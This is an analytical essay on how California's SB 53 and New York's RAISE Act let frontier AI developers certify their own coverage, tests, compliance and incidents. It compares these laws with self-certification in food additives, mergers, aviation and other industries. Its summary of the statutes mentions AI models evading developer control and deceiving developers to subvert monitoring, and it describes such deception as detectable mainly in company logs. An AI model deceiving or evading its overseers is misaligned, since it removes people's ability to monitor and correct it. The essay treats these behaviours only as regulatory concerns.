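# Self-certification in other industries as a precedent for state frontier AI laws

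## What California and New York leave AI developers to decide for themselves

Under self-certification, a firm, not a regulator, states that it meets a requirement or falls in a legal category. American regulators have relied on this method for decades. Carmakers run emissions tests on their own vehicles, executives certify the accuracy of their companies' financial reports, factories report their own pollution, and food companies may decide for themselves that an ingredient is safe. California and New York have now applied the method to the companies that train the largest artificial intelligence models, California through the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York through the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act.

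California's governor approved SB 53 on September 29, 2025 (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025), and the law took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. New York passed its own law in 2025, then rewrote it to be much closer to California's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final text on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. The earlier version identified the largest developers by the computing power they used. The amendment replaced that test with California's revenue test and cut the maximum penalties from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones to $1 million and $3 million, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

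Both laws address "catastrophic risk", which they define as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. Neither law requires developers to get official approval before releasing a model. Legislators in both states noted that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, though some disclosed too little. They made publication compulsory but left most of the frameworks' content to the companies.

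A company therefore certifies four things. It certifies its status when it decides whether the law covers it, its test results when it publishes the findings of its own risk assessments, its compliance when it states that it has followed its own safety rules, and its incidents when it reports an event to the state or concludes that it need not. A false test result appears in a public document, where somebody may challenge it. A company that wrongly decides the law doesn't cover it publishes no such document and makes none of the other three statements.

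### Deciding whether the law applies

The enacted text of California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) and the final text of New York's RAISE Act, published by the New York State Senate, have nearly identical definitions. A *foundation model* is trained on a broad data set, designed for general output, and adaptable to many different tasks. A *frontier model* is a foundation model whose training took more than 10^26 (a hundred trillion trillion) arithmetic operations, whether integer or floating-point. A *frontier developer* is anyone who has trained a frontier model or begun to train one. A *large frontier developer* is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Large frontier developers have the heavier duties.

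To work out whether it is a frontier developer, a company first has to count its training compute, including the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material modification. Suppose a company uses 8 × 10^25 operations on the original run, which is below the 10^26 threshold, and a few months later uses another 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning to make the same model better at programming. The total is now 1.1 × 10^26, so the company has become a frontier developer without training a new model. A company that intends a run to exceed 10^26 operations is a frontier developer from the start of that run, so it also has to forecast its compute.

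Neither law prescribes a method for counting compute. They don't mention training runs that the company abandoned halfway, or the compute it spent having another model write training data. These omissions don't matter for a model at ten times the threshold, but two careful engineers could disagree about whether a model close to the threshold crosses it, and the company decides which answer to use.

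It is less clear whether a company that fine-tunes another developer's model is a frontier developer. Read alone, the clause that adds the compute of the original training run to that of later modifications could make a small company's lightly adjusted copy of a large model a new frontier model. The small company probably still falls outside the definition of frontier developer, which depends on the compute that the company itself has used or intends to use. Legal guidance is clearer about companies that don't modify models. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) places companies that only use, license, host or build applications on other developers' models outside the definition. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, a compliance guide, agrees that buying an AI product does not make a business a frontier developer,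 but advises a closer look if the business does training, fine-tuning or material modification.

The revenue test includes a developer's affiliates, meaning anyone who controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controlling owner with it, directly or through intermediaries. A small laboratory inside a large technology group therefore counts the whole group's sales. The statutes do not set a percentage for "control", which leaves some room for argument over a laboratory with one dominant investor. The test uses revenue from the preceding calendar year, so a start-up that first passes $500 million in 2026 becomes a large frontier developer in January 2027, and neither statute provides a grace period.

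New York adds a geographical test. The RAISE Act applies only to frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. It exempts Empire AI, the state's public-private computing partnership, and academic research at accredited New York colleges. The National Law Review guide suggests that a company write a "coverage memorandum" recording the model's classification, the assumptions behind the compute figure, affiliate revenue, New York connections and any exceptions. This is sensible, but the statute does not require the company to write the memorandum or show it to anyone.

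### California has no register, and New York has one that companies enter themselves

SB 53 as enacted creates no register or public list of developers and gives no agency the power to designate a company as covered. State officials learn that a company considers itself covered when it publishes the required documents or submits a filing. If a company does neither, the statute gives officials no list of expected companies to check for missing ones.

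California's legislators seem to have recognized the difficulty. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend to the Legislature whether to update the three definitions. It must consider how well a person can tell, before training or deploying a model, whether the law will cover them, how complicated that determination is, and whether parties other than the developer can verify it. The stated aim is earlier and simpler determinations that outsiders can check. The definitions stay in force until the Legislature changes them.

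New York went further by barring large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they have a current disclosure statement on file and have paid their share of the cost of running the law. They file the statement with the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services. The statement must give the company's names and addresses, three points of contact and its major owners (those with 5 percent or more of a private company, or 50 percent or more of a listed one). The company renews it every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model changes or the information changes materially. DIGIT publishes a list of the companies that have filed.

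Hochul announced DIGIT's first full-time hire, Marc Gilman, in September 2026, according to *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*, a report by the local radio station WRFA. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reported that the office's registration portal opened on November 10, 2026. Large frontier developers must register by January 1, 2027. The office can also write regulations, but the instructions that National Law Review described in late November were issued as guidance instead, including a deadline of 30 days after each quarter ends for the confidential risk summaries.

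New York's register is a limited improvement on California's silence, because each company still decides for itself whether it is a large frontier developer that must file. The law does not list training compute or revenue, the two numbers that determine coverage, among the contents of the disclosure statement, although DIGIT may ask for more. Readers also can't use the register to identify a company that should have filed but did not, unless they already suspect that company. A company that fails to file faces a civil penalty of $1,000 a day, after notice and a hearing. When reporters asked how the state would pursue such companies, a spokesperson declined to give details, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

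### Writing the rules, running the tests and reporting on both

Once a company has concluded that it is a large frontier developer, it must write a *frontier AI framework* explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk, publish it on its website and comply with it. Both states list ten subjects for the framework, including the thresholds at which a model's capabilities would count as dangerous, the precautions that follow, the security of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), the use of outside evaluators, and the risks of using the model inside the company. California requires the company to describe how it "approaches" these subjects, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them.

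Neither state sets the danger thresholds. Each company must define its own and state what it will do when they are reached, so it could comply by setting lenient thresholds and keeping to them. Neither law requires the company to hire outside evaluators, but its framework must cover its approach to using them, and its later reports must say how far they were involved. Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027, adds independent audits. The company must review its framework at least once a year and publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification. It can therefore drop an inconvenient commitment publicly, but it may not keep the commitment on its website and ignore it.

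Every frontier developer must publish a *transparency report* before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. A developer below the revenue line has to give only its website, a means of contact, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any restrictions on use, none of which is a safety finding. A large frontier developer must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its framework. It can include all this in the "system card" or "model card" that developers commonly publish with a new model.

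Companies may black out parts of these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other law. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as the reason for removing it allows, and keep the full version for five years. Neither law gives the state a procedure for obtaining that version, so an investigator would have to rely on other legal powers.

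Other material goes only to the state. Large frontier developers send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, meaning the use of a model by the company's own staff and systems. By default, they send these every three months, to the Office of Emergency Services (the state's disaster agency) in California and to DIGIT in New York. A California developer may set a different reasonable schedule by informing the agency in writing, whereas in New York DIGIT must agree to it. Both states exempt the summaries from their public records laws, so a journalist or a rival cannot compare what a company told the state with what it told the public.

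The New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research, at Binghamton University, will test advanced models independently and help DIGIT review the frameworks. Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* notes that the center can study only what companies disclose publicly, which leaves out unreleased models.

### Deciding whether an event is reportable

All frontier developers, large or not, must report a *critical safety incident*. Legislators in both states defined four kinds:

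- someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or removes them, and death or bodily injury results;
- harm results from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass;
- the developer loses control of a frontier model and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

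The list of critical safety incidents is narrow. Theft of a company's model weights does not by itself count as one if nobody is injured. Incidents that involve death, injury or enormous damage would be hard to hide for long, since there would be victims. Outsiders depend most on the company's candor to learn of deception by a model, because it takes place in the company's own systems and often only its staff will see the logs. The company also has the most latitude over these incidents, because it must judge whether the behavior shows "materially increased" risk, a phrase that neither statute explains.

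California gives companies 15 days from discovering an incident to report it. New York gives them 72 hours, starting either when the company determines that an incident has occurred or when it learns enough facts to reasonably believe that one has. The second trigger makes it harder for a company to extend the deadline by delaying its determination. In both states a company that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours, and in New York this notice does not replace the 72-hour report, according to Infobae. Members of the public may also report suspected incidents.

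Incident reports go to the same two offices as the internal-use summaries and are also exempt from public records requests. The public gets an annual report with anonymized, aggregated information, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York. Each office may accept a sufficiently strict federal reporting rule in place of its own, in which case the developer declares that it will follow the federal rule.

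### False statements, lawsuits and penalties

Both states prohibit frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage it. Large frontier developers also may not make such statements about whether they have implemented and complied with their frameworks. The bans exempt statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. But neither state prescribes a testing method, so the statutes would give a court little basis for deciding whether a company's optimistic reading of its own tests was reasonable.

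California's ban on false statements does not mention training compute or revenue. A company that misstated either number to explain why the law did not apply to it would not obviously breach the ban, but if it was in fact a large frontier developer, it would be liable for the documents it failed to publish. In New York, false information in a disclosure statement carries the same penalty as failing to file, $1,000 a day until the company corrects it.

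For the main duties, the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation in California, and $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one in New York. The amount depends on severity, and neither statute defines what counts as a single violation. The penalties apply to four failures: not publishing or transmitting a required document, making a prohibited false statement, not reporting an incident, and not following one's own framework. Both penalty clauses cover only large frontier developers. A frontier developer with $400 million in revenue that conceals an incident breaks the law but faces no fine under these clauses, though other laws may still apply.

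Only the state attorney general can sue for the penalties, and New York's act expressly rules out private suits over violations. New York Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on November 17, 2026, as reported in EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

California's SB 53 gives the state attorney general a source of information that New York's RAISE Act lacks. It protects "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not retaliate against them for disclosing information to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague, or use a contract to prevent such disclosures. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety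 through catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated the act. Large frontier developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who raised the concern.

SB 53 itself allows private lawsuits only by employees who suffer retaliation for a disclosure. Once the employee shows that the disclosure probably contributed to the punishment, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way regardless. The whistleblower chapter counts some incidents that damage only property, but an engineer who happens to discover a false compute figure may not be a covered employee and would then have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The final text of New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section.

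How far a state can trust what companies certify under such rules depends on three quantities that can't be determined from the statutes alone. The *misreporting rate* is the share of reports, or of firms, whose statements are false or missing, whether or not anyone has noticed. The *detection probability* is the chance that someone discovers a given false or missing report. The *expected penalty* is the detection probability multiplied by the penalty for being caught, so a $1 million fine with a one-in-ten chance of detection gives an expected penalty of $100,000. California's law is less than a year old and New York's has not yet taken effect, so industries that have certified themselves for decades offer a better basis for estimating these numbers.

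## Three readings of the record in other industries

People who have looked at those industries with AI in mind disagree about what lessons to draw from them. Some think a company's own reports are good enough as long as the law penalizes false ones. Others think such reports fail unless somebody outside the company checks them. Still others doubt that the older industries are much of a guide, because firms in them certify against an established test or standard, and AI developers have none for catastrophic risk.

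### The case for disclosure backed by penalties

SB 53 followed a broader AI safety bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. eWeek's *Anthropic Backs SB 53* reports that Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, said the new bill moved away from liability and toward transparency, and that it made the big developers' voluntary safety commitments legally enforceable. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, endorsed the bill and praised it for relying on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before.

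The argument starts from the fact that a developer has run its own tests and can read its own logs, while a state agency would have to build that expertise from very little. Even advocates of stronger oversight accept that developers know more. Newsom asked a group of academics for advice in the month of his veto. The result, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), acknowledges that the leading laboratories have the most complete information about their models' capabilities and risks.

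Publication lets many people test a developer's claims. Bommasani and colleagues would often favor public disclosure over disclosure to an agency alone, because governments have limited resources and citizens, journalists and academics are often the first to identify harm from a technology. A researcher with access to a released model can compare its behavior with the published risk assessment. If the two conflict, the attorney general can sue over the written statement.

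The burden is also low, because the largest developers had already promised much of what the law requires. Encode AI, an advocacy group that co-sponsored SB 53, said the bill would "level the playing field" by turning commitments made by companies such as Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic into law. Without a law, a company that quietly abandons its commitments saves time and money that rivals still spend on keeping theirs.

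State fines may not be the only penalty. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue that voluntary safety standards already have some force in American courts, which judge negligence by what is reasonable, not only by what is customary. In a 1932 case, a court faulted a tugboat for lacking a working radio receiver, although most tugboats lacked one, because a receiver cost little compared with the lost cargo. If they are right, a developer that publishes a safety framework and ignores it could face damages much larger than the state's maximum fine if somebody is hurt, while a careful developer's records would help its defense.

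The CE mark, which manufacturers put on many products sold in the European Union, is a good precedent for this position. The manufacturer declares that its product meets the relevant safety rules, keeps the technical file and accepts legal responsibility if the declaration is wrong. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is otherwise critical of self-certification but cites the CE mark as a case where self-declaration works. However, manufacturers must also test against harmonized standards, high-risk products need review by an accredited third party, and regulators spot-check goods and can order recalls. The CE mark is therefore weak evidence for self-declaration without such outside checks.

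Supporters of disclosure and advocates of outside checks both use the slogan "trust but verify", but they mean different things by "verify". Anthropic said SB 53's disclosure requirements implement the principle. Wiener's office likewise said in a press release that transparency into companies' safety protocols drew on the working group's recommendations. Bommasani and colleagues, who took no position on any bill, meant that someone other than the developer could check its claims, with legal protection for whistleblowers and outside researchers. SB 53 protects some whistleblowers but lets developers decide whether to use outside evaluators.

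### The case for outside verification

Bommasani and colleagues based their recommendation partly on historical cases in which regulation could have changed the outcome. Tobacco is their harshest example. In 1954 an American Cancer Society study found a 52 percent higher death rate among smokers. The manufacturers' own research confirmed the danger, yet that same year they paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty. The companies lobbied against strong warnings, and when federal regulation began in 1966, it required one line on the packet saying that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". Lawsuits eventually exposed the internal evidence. In 1998 the four largest companies settled with 52 state and territory attorneys general, at an estimated cost of $200 billion to $240 billion over the first 25 years.

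The energy industry behaved similarly. A 1968 report commissioned by the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade body, described a 25 percent rise in atmospheric carbon dioxide by 2000 as realistic. ExxonMobil's researchers later modeled global warming with 63 to 83 percent accuracy, while the company publicly called such projections uncertain. In 1980 the institute published an optimistic booklet about fossil fuels, six months after an engineer warned its climate task force that warming could "bring world economic growth to a halt".

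These cases are limited precedents for the two state laws because neither industry was certifying its risk research under a disclosure law. Bommasani and colleagues present tobacco as an example of what companies do without mandated transparency, so the example supports compulsory disclosure at least as well as compulsory verification. The better evidence for verification is that tobacco companies kept confusing the public for years after independent scientists published their findings. Bommasani and colleagues also caution that they don't assume AI companies have the same motives as oil and tobacco companies.

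Boeing is a closer match, because it certified its own work within a regulatory system. Brundage and colleagues describe how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) gradually delegated its authority until Boeing was certifying 96 percent of the parts of its 737 MAX airliner. The Boeing employees doing this work were supposed to represent the FAA's interests. In internal surveys, 39 percent perceived "undue pressure" from management and 29 percent feared consequences if they reported safety concerns. Two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people, and Congress restricted self-certification of safety-critical systems in 2020.

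Brundage and colleagues argue that a company can misjudge its own product without intending to deceive anyone, because staff who work closely together tend to share blind spots and the company wants to release the product. They also argue that the public can't do the checking. Many of the details that matter, such as how a model might help with a weapon, should stay confidential, and others need an expert to interpret them. If outsiders can't distinguish a careful developer from a careless one, the careless one can make the same claims at lower cost, and its failure may then harm the whole industry. In 2008 a Chinese company sold baby formula contaminated with the chemical melamine, thousands of babies went to the hospital, and Chinese consumers distrusted the whole country's milk for at least a decade.

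Brundage and colleagues report that British and American government institutes have already found safety problems in AI models by testing them before release, and that the developers then fixed those problems. Some of the paper's authors work for organizations that evaluate AI models or certify products, so they have a professional interest in its recommendation. But they acknowledge that audits have a poor record of detecting deliberate fraud, and their examples include Enron and Wirecard, which collapsed despite having outside auditors.

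The bigger weakness is that these cases are all famous disasters. Aviation has an exceptional safety record, according to the same paper, and the 737 MAX case is weak evidence of how often manufacturers' certificates are wrong. Knowing that would require a misreporting rate for a whole industry, including the firms that never made the news.

Bommasani and colleagues also give examples of regulation that worked. American regulators evaluate pesticides through toxicity studies. Building codes set a maximum stair height of 7.5 inches. Since 1968 every new American car has been required to have seat belts, which the federal highway safety agency credits with saving more than 8,900 lives a year over four decades. For stairs and seat belts, officials wrote a specific requirement, and anyone could check whether a company had met it by measuring a stair or looking inside a car.

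### The case against the comparison

Nobody has written a standard for a model's contribution to catastrophic risk that is as specific as a building code's rule on stair height. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) explored this problem in *An FDA for AI?*, which asks whether the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) system for approving medicines could be adapted to frontier AI. They call that system *approval regulation*, in which a regulator requires a company to test a product and uses the results to decide whether the company may sell it. They identified six conditions that make approval regulation feasible for medicines and examined how far AI meets them.

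| Condition | Medicines | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| A definable product | The law regulates a specific molecule | Developers and customers keep modifying models, and it is unclear when a modified model counts as new |
| Identifiable companies | Cost, patents and regulation make the companies well known | The main developers are well known, but cheaper training could add many small ones |
| Tests that measure risk | Trials estimate how often known harms, such as liver damage, occur | Nobody knows whether probabilities can be assigned to the worst harms, and tests favor harms that people have already imagined |
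| Visible testing | Companies must register a drug with the FDA to study it in the United States | Developers share little and may not document some internal tests |
| Visible development | Insurers and licensed prescribers make secret sales difficult | Large training runs may be visible to data-center operators, but many small laboratories would be harder to watch |
| Supporting institutions | The number of companies is manageable, and doctors and scientists enforce professional standards | Comparable institutions are at an early stage |

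Even under these favorable conditions, companies do not always do what they agreed to do. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments (31 percent) to do further research. They also make a comparison with bank supervision, which relies on far more staff than any AI regulator has. American government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022.

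California and New York don't require approval, so these objections don't apply directly to their laws. But a company's certificate can only be false if there is a standard to compare it with. Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* proposes a useful test of any AI rule, which is whether a regulator can use it to judge a company against something other than the company's own choices. The European Union's AI Act was supposed to pass this test through technical standards written by independent bodies, but those bodies missed their August 2025 deadline. The EU has since postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Meanwhile, companies are defining compliance for themselves, and courts may end up judging them by those definitions because there are no others.

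Employment law is an example of how regulators can fill such a gap. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act forbids hiring practices that produce unjustified disparities between groups, but does not specify how to measure a disparity. For paper-and-pencil tests, federal guidelines from 1978 set out how employers should compare pass rates, what difference would indicate a problem, and what kind of study would show that a test predicted job performance. No agency has done the same for hiring software that uses machine learning. SB 53 and the RAISE Act leave a similar gap, since each developer sets its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

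The product is also hard to define. Ball (2025) points out in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that developers update their models almost weekly. Rules based on the size of the original training run missed the first "reasoning" models, which owed much of their ability to later reinforcement learning. California and New York fixed that problem by counting later training toward the compute threshold. Ball doubts the usual approaches to regulation but still wants checks from outside the company. He would regulate the company instead of the model, and developers that opted in to certification by government-authorized private bodies would get protection from some lawsuits.

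The lack of a standard is a problem for verification too. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that auditors need meaningful standards, and that confirming a trivial claim, such as that a company "thought about safety", has little value.

Critics of the comparison can overstate their case, however. Drug regulation began without most of the conditions in the table. The 1906 Pure Food and Drugs Act gave officials power only over medicines already on the market. Congress added review before sale in the 1930s and required proof of effectiveness in 1962, as pharmacology and statistics improved. Carpenter and Ezell think lighter rules for AI could generate the knowledge that stricter ones would need, although they worry that a catastrophe might come first. Some older methods also partly transfer to AI. Kierans and colleagues cite research in which hazard-analysis techniques from aviation and medical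 devices found problems in machine-learning systems, but needed continuous monitoring after release to remain workable.

The objection is also much stronger for some of a developer's statements than for others. There is no settled standard for deciding whether a model's test results show an acceptable risk, but there is one for deciding whether a company earned more than $500 million last year, published its framework or reported an injury within 72 hours. A record of how honestly other firms answered simple questions like these is relevant to AI, even if no one ever agrees on how to test a model.

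### What the disagreement turns on

Much of this dispute is about facts that other industries can help establish. The case for disclosure depends on companies correctly identifying themselves as covered by the rules and on misreporting being fairly rare. If firms often misreport even quantities they can measure with an ordinary instrument, then the lack of an agreed test for AI can't be the main obstacle to trustworthy reports, and writing one would not be enough.

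Who notices a false report matters just as much. Journalists and researchers may catch most of them, or it may be employees and people with access to a second set of records that the public does not have. The chance of discovery also affects whether fines are large enough to change a company's behavior. Advocates of verification need to show that auditors catch false statements that others miss, even when the company being audited pays them.

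## Whether firms place themselves inside the rules

Several American and European laws that apply only to some firms rely at least partly on the firms to determine whether they are covered. The closest parallels to SB 53 and the RAISE Act in other industries involve this arrangement, called *self-determined coverage*.

Firms end up outside self-certification laws for different reasons. Some misread a definition or miscount in good faith. Some simply don't file, which may or may not be legal. Others structure their deals to stay below the threshold, for instance by moving part of a price into a separate contract. A clearer definition would reduce honest errors, and a list of firms that should have filed would help identify those that didn't, but neither would affect firms that have made themselves exempt.

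### Food ingredients that the regulator has never heard of

Since 1958, American law has required the FDA to approve a new food additive before anyone sells it. The law exempts substances that qualified experts generally recognize as safe (GRAS) for their intended use. PBS's *What additives are in your food?* gives salt and vinegar as examples of what Congress had in mind. According to FDA's *Substances Generally Recognized as Safe*, an economic analysis of a proposed reform, a GRAS use must meet the same standard of "reasonable certainty of no harm" as an approved additive, and the data that establish its safety must be public. But a company may decide for itself that its ingredient passes this test, and then sell it without approval and without telling the FDA.

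Companies may voluntarily notify the FDA of their conclusions. Between 1998 and March 2025 the agency accepted 1,309 notices for evaluation, from 673 notifiers, and closed 1,215 of them. It had no questions about 961 (79 percent) and found that 23 (2 percent) gave an insufficient basis for the company's conclusion. For the other 231 (19 percent), the company asked the agency to stop evaluating.

A company that withdraws its notice can still treat the ingredient as safe. *Secret GRAS*, a report by the advocacy organization Environmental Working Group, describes a Japanese company that notified the FDA about the neurotransmitter GABA in 2008 and again in 2015. It withdrew both notices after the agency raised concerns, including missing reproductive toxicity studies and estimated exposures above safe levels. Companies still sell GABA in supplements such as chocolates. The maker of the memory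 supplement Prevagen also withdrew a notice, about a jellyfish protein, after the FDA asked questions, and now says the protein has "self-affirmed GRAS status" (GRAS stands for "generally recognized as safe"). These are selected cases, and other companies may have withdrawn to collect better data, so the 19 percent is not a failure rate.

Nobody knows how many companies never file. The FDA bases its estimate on a 2011 study, which estimated from food industry interviews and a review of public notices that human food contained about 1,000 undisclosed substances. The FDA treats that figure as a minimum, assumes a maximum of 3,000 for human and animal food together, and uses the midpoint of 2,000. Assuming that companies that never file have as many substances each as those that do, it estimates that about 1,028 never file. At the midpoint, the agency has received no notice for about 60 percent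 of the substances that companies have judged safe on their own. The share would be 43 percent with 1,000 undisclosed substances and 70 percent with 3,000. The FDA separately counts 1,740 flavorings judged safe by a panel run by the flavor industry's trade association.

To estimate costs, the FDA also assumes that undisclosed substances resemble the ones in its files. But a company with weak evidence has more reason to avoid the agency's questions than a company with strong evidence. Inadequate evidence is therefore probably more common among undisclosed substances than among the notices, 2 percent of which the FDA found inadequate.

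EWG lists 111 substances that companies have declared safe without notifying the FDA, and found 49 of them among the ingredients of thousands of products in a federal database of food labels. Some of the companies had announced their conclusions to potential customers. EWG acknowledges that a substance on the list is not necessarily harmful. It also claims that nearly 99 percent of new food chemicals since 2000 entered the market through the GRAS exemption. That figure compares 863 notices that companies did send to the FDA with 10 additives that the agency reviewed under the stricter procedure, so it does not show how many substances went unreported.

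The FDA has sometimes learned about an ingredient because it made people ill. In 2022 nearly 400 people became seriously ill after eating products made with tara flour, whose makers had never filed a notice. The agency acknowledges in its analysis that it may discover an unsafe ingredient only after a public health concern emerges.

In March 2025 Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. directed the FDA to explore new rules. NutraIngredients' *FDA proposes mandatory GRAS notifications* (2026) describes the administration's aim at the time as eliminating self-affirmation. The rule that the FDA proposed in August 2026 is milder. *FDA Proposes Mandatory GRAS Notifications for Ingredients Introduced to U.S. Food Supply* (Henderson, 2026) explains that companies would have to notify the agency of their safety conclusions but could still reach those conclusions alone, and could sell the ingredient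 before filing or while the FDA was evaluating the notice. A company that withdrew its notice would no longer meet the requirement. For a limited time, companies could use a simpler procedure for ingredients already on sale, and the FDA would publish those submissions without endorsing them.

The FDA's proposal to make GRAS notices mandatory has little force against a company that files nothing. Consumer Reports' *A Regulatory Mirage* (2026) points out that food containing an unreported ingredient would not count as adulterated and could stay on the market. The FDA would only treat the missing notice as a factor in deciding which substances to review first, and it can't prioritize a substance it doesn't know about. Even this limited requirement may not survive. Experts quoted in AgFunderNews' *GRAS overhaul* expect legal challenges, and Gibson Dunn's *FDA Proposes Mandatory GRAS Notification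 for Food Substances* (2026) refers to commentary that the agency lacks the authority to make notices compulsory. The comment period runs until December 9, 2026.

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, which would have made it unlawful to sell or use a GRAS substance in food unless someone had submitted a detailed report to the state and the report appeared in a public database, according to Greenberg Traurig's *NY Governor Vetoes State’s Food Safety And Chemical Disclosure Act* (2026). The bill exempted independently owned businesses with 100 or fewer employees and substances that the FDA had already cleared. Governor Hochul vetoed it on November 20, 2026, less than eight months after she signed the final RAISE Act. National Law Review's *Governor Hochul Vetoes New York GRAS Disclosure Bill* (2026) reports that she considered food additives a federal matter and objected to the cost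 to the state. She had accepted a state register for AI developers, which covers far fewer companies and is funded by their fees.

### Mergers kept below the reporting threshold

A firm can easily stay silent about a food ingredient because the law sets no numerical threshold, but American merger law does set one. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, firms planning a merger above a certain size must notify the federal antitrust agencies and wait, usually for up to 30 days, before they complete it. The firms value the deal themselves and file nothing if it falls below the threshold. A merger below the threshold is still illegal if it harms competition, but the agencies have to find out about it by other means.

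Most American mergers fall below the threshold for reporting to antitrust authorities. Wollmann's *How to Get Away with Merger* gives the current threshold as $134 million, though much higher ones apply in many cases. Congress raised the threshold in 2001, from at most $15 million to $50 million. In *Stealth Consolidation*, Wollmann (2019) compared the deals that became exempt with deals whose treatment did not change. This comparison removes trends, such as a stock market boom, that affect both groups alike. Investigations of the newly exempt deals fell to almost zero, while mergers between competitors rose sharply. Wollmann attributes effectively all of that rise to firms responding to the reduced scrutiny.

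This could happen without any firm making a false statement. If a firm would previously have abandoned a merger with a rival because the agencies would see it, the firm could now lawfully merge unobserved. Firms also had a stronger reason to choose deals of exempt size.

The harm from these mergers is harder to establish than their number. Stapp (2019), in *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*, objected that Wollmann's paper left open whether the extra mergers damaged competition. A merger of two competitors may make them more efficient. Wollmann partly addresses this in a later paper on kidney dialysis, *How to Get Away with Merger*. He found that exempt mergers of dialysis providers almost completely avoided enforcement, increased concentration and led to worse care, as measured by hospitalization and death rates. Harm is relatively easy to find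 in dialysis, because patients need regular treatment near home and a small merger can remove most of the local choice.

Other researchers looked for signs that firms adjust the deals themselves. If firms ignored the threshold, the number of deals should change smoothly with their value, so researchers can use the deals above and well below it to estimate how many there should be just below it. Kepler, Naiker and Stewart (2023), in *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition*, found about 40 percent more deals just below the threshold than expected. The threshold has moved with the size of the economy for two decades, so a preference for round prices is unlikely to explain the excess.

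The deals in this cluster tended to have contract terms that left more room to negotiate a lower official value. *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition* lists contingent payments, which the buyer makes later if certain conditions are met; extra compensation for the target's managers; and extended liability insurance for its directors. Each can give the sellers or their managers something of value while reducing the stated price. The targets were mostly private companies, which have no stock market price to compare with the stated one. Share values, profit margins and product prices rose for the buyers and their competitors after these deals, which suggests that some of the deals would have worried a regulator.

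A size threshold can exempt harmful mergers even when no firm manipulates the size of its deal. Aggarwal and Baxamusa (2025), in *Stealth Mergers and Investment Outcomes*, studied unreported mergers with publicly traded targets, where such manipulation is unlikely. These mergers were still followed by less research spending, fewer patents and weaker competition than reported ones.

The threshold can also use the wrong measure. Some merger rules depend on the book value of the acquired assets, but accounting standards keep most intangible capital, such as a company's own research, off the balance sheet. A buyer can therefore stay below the threshold without hiding anything. *Competition Enforcement and Accounting for Intangible Capital*, a draft paper by Kepler, McClure and Stewart (2024), found that this omission leaves thousands of acquisitions unreported. The buyers in those deals gained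 higher share values and charged higher markups.

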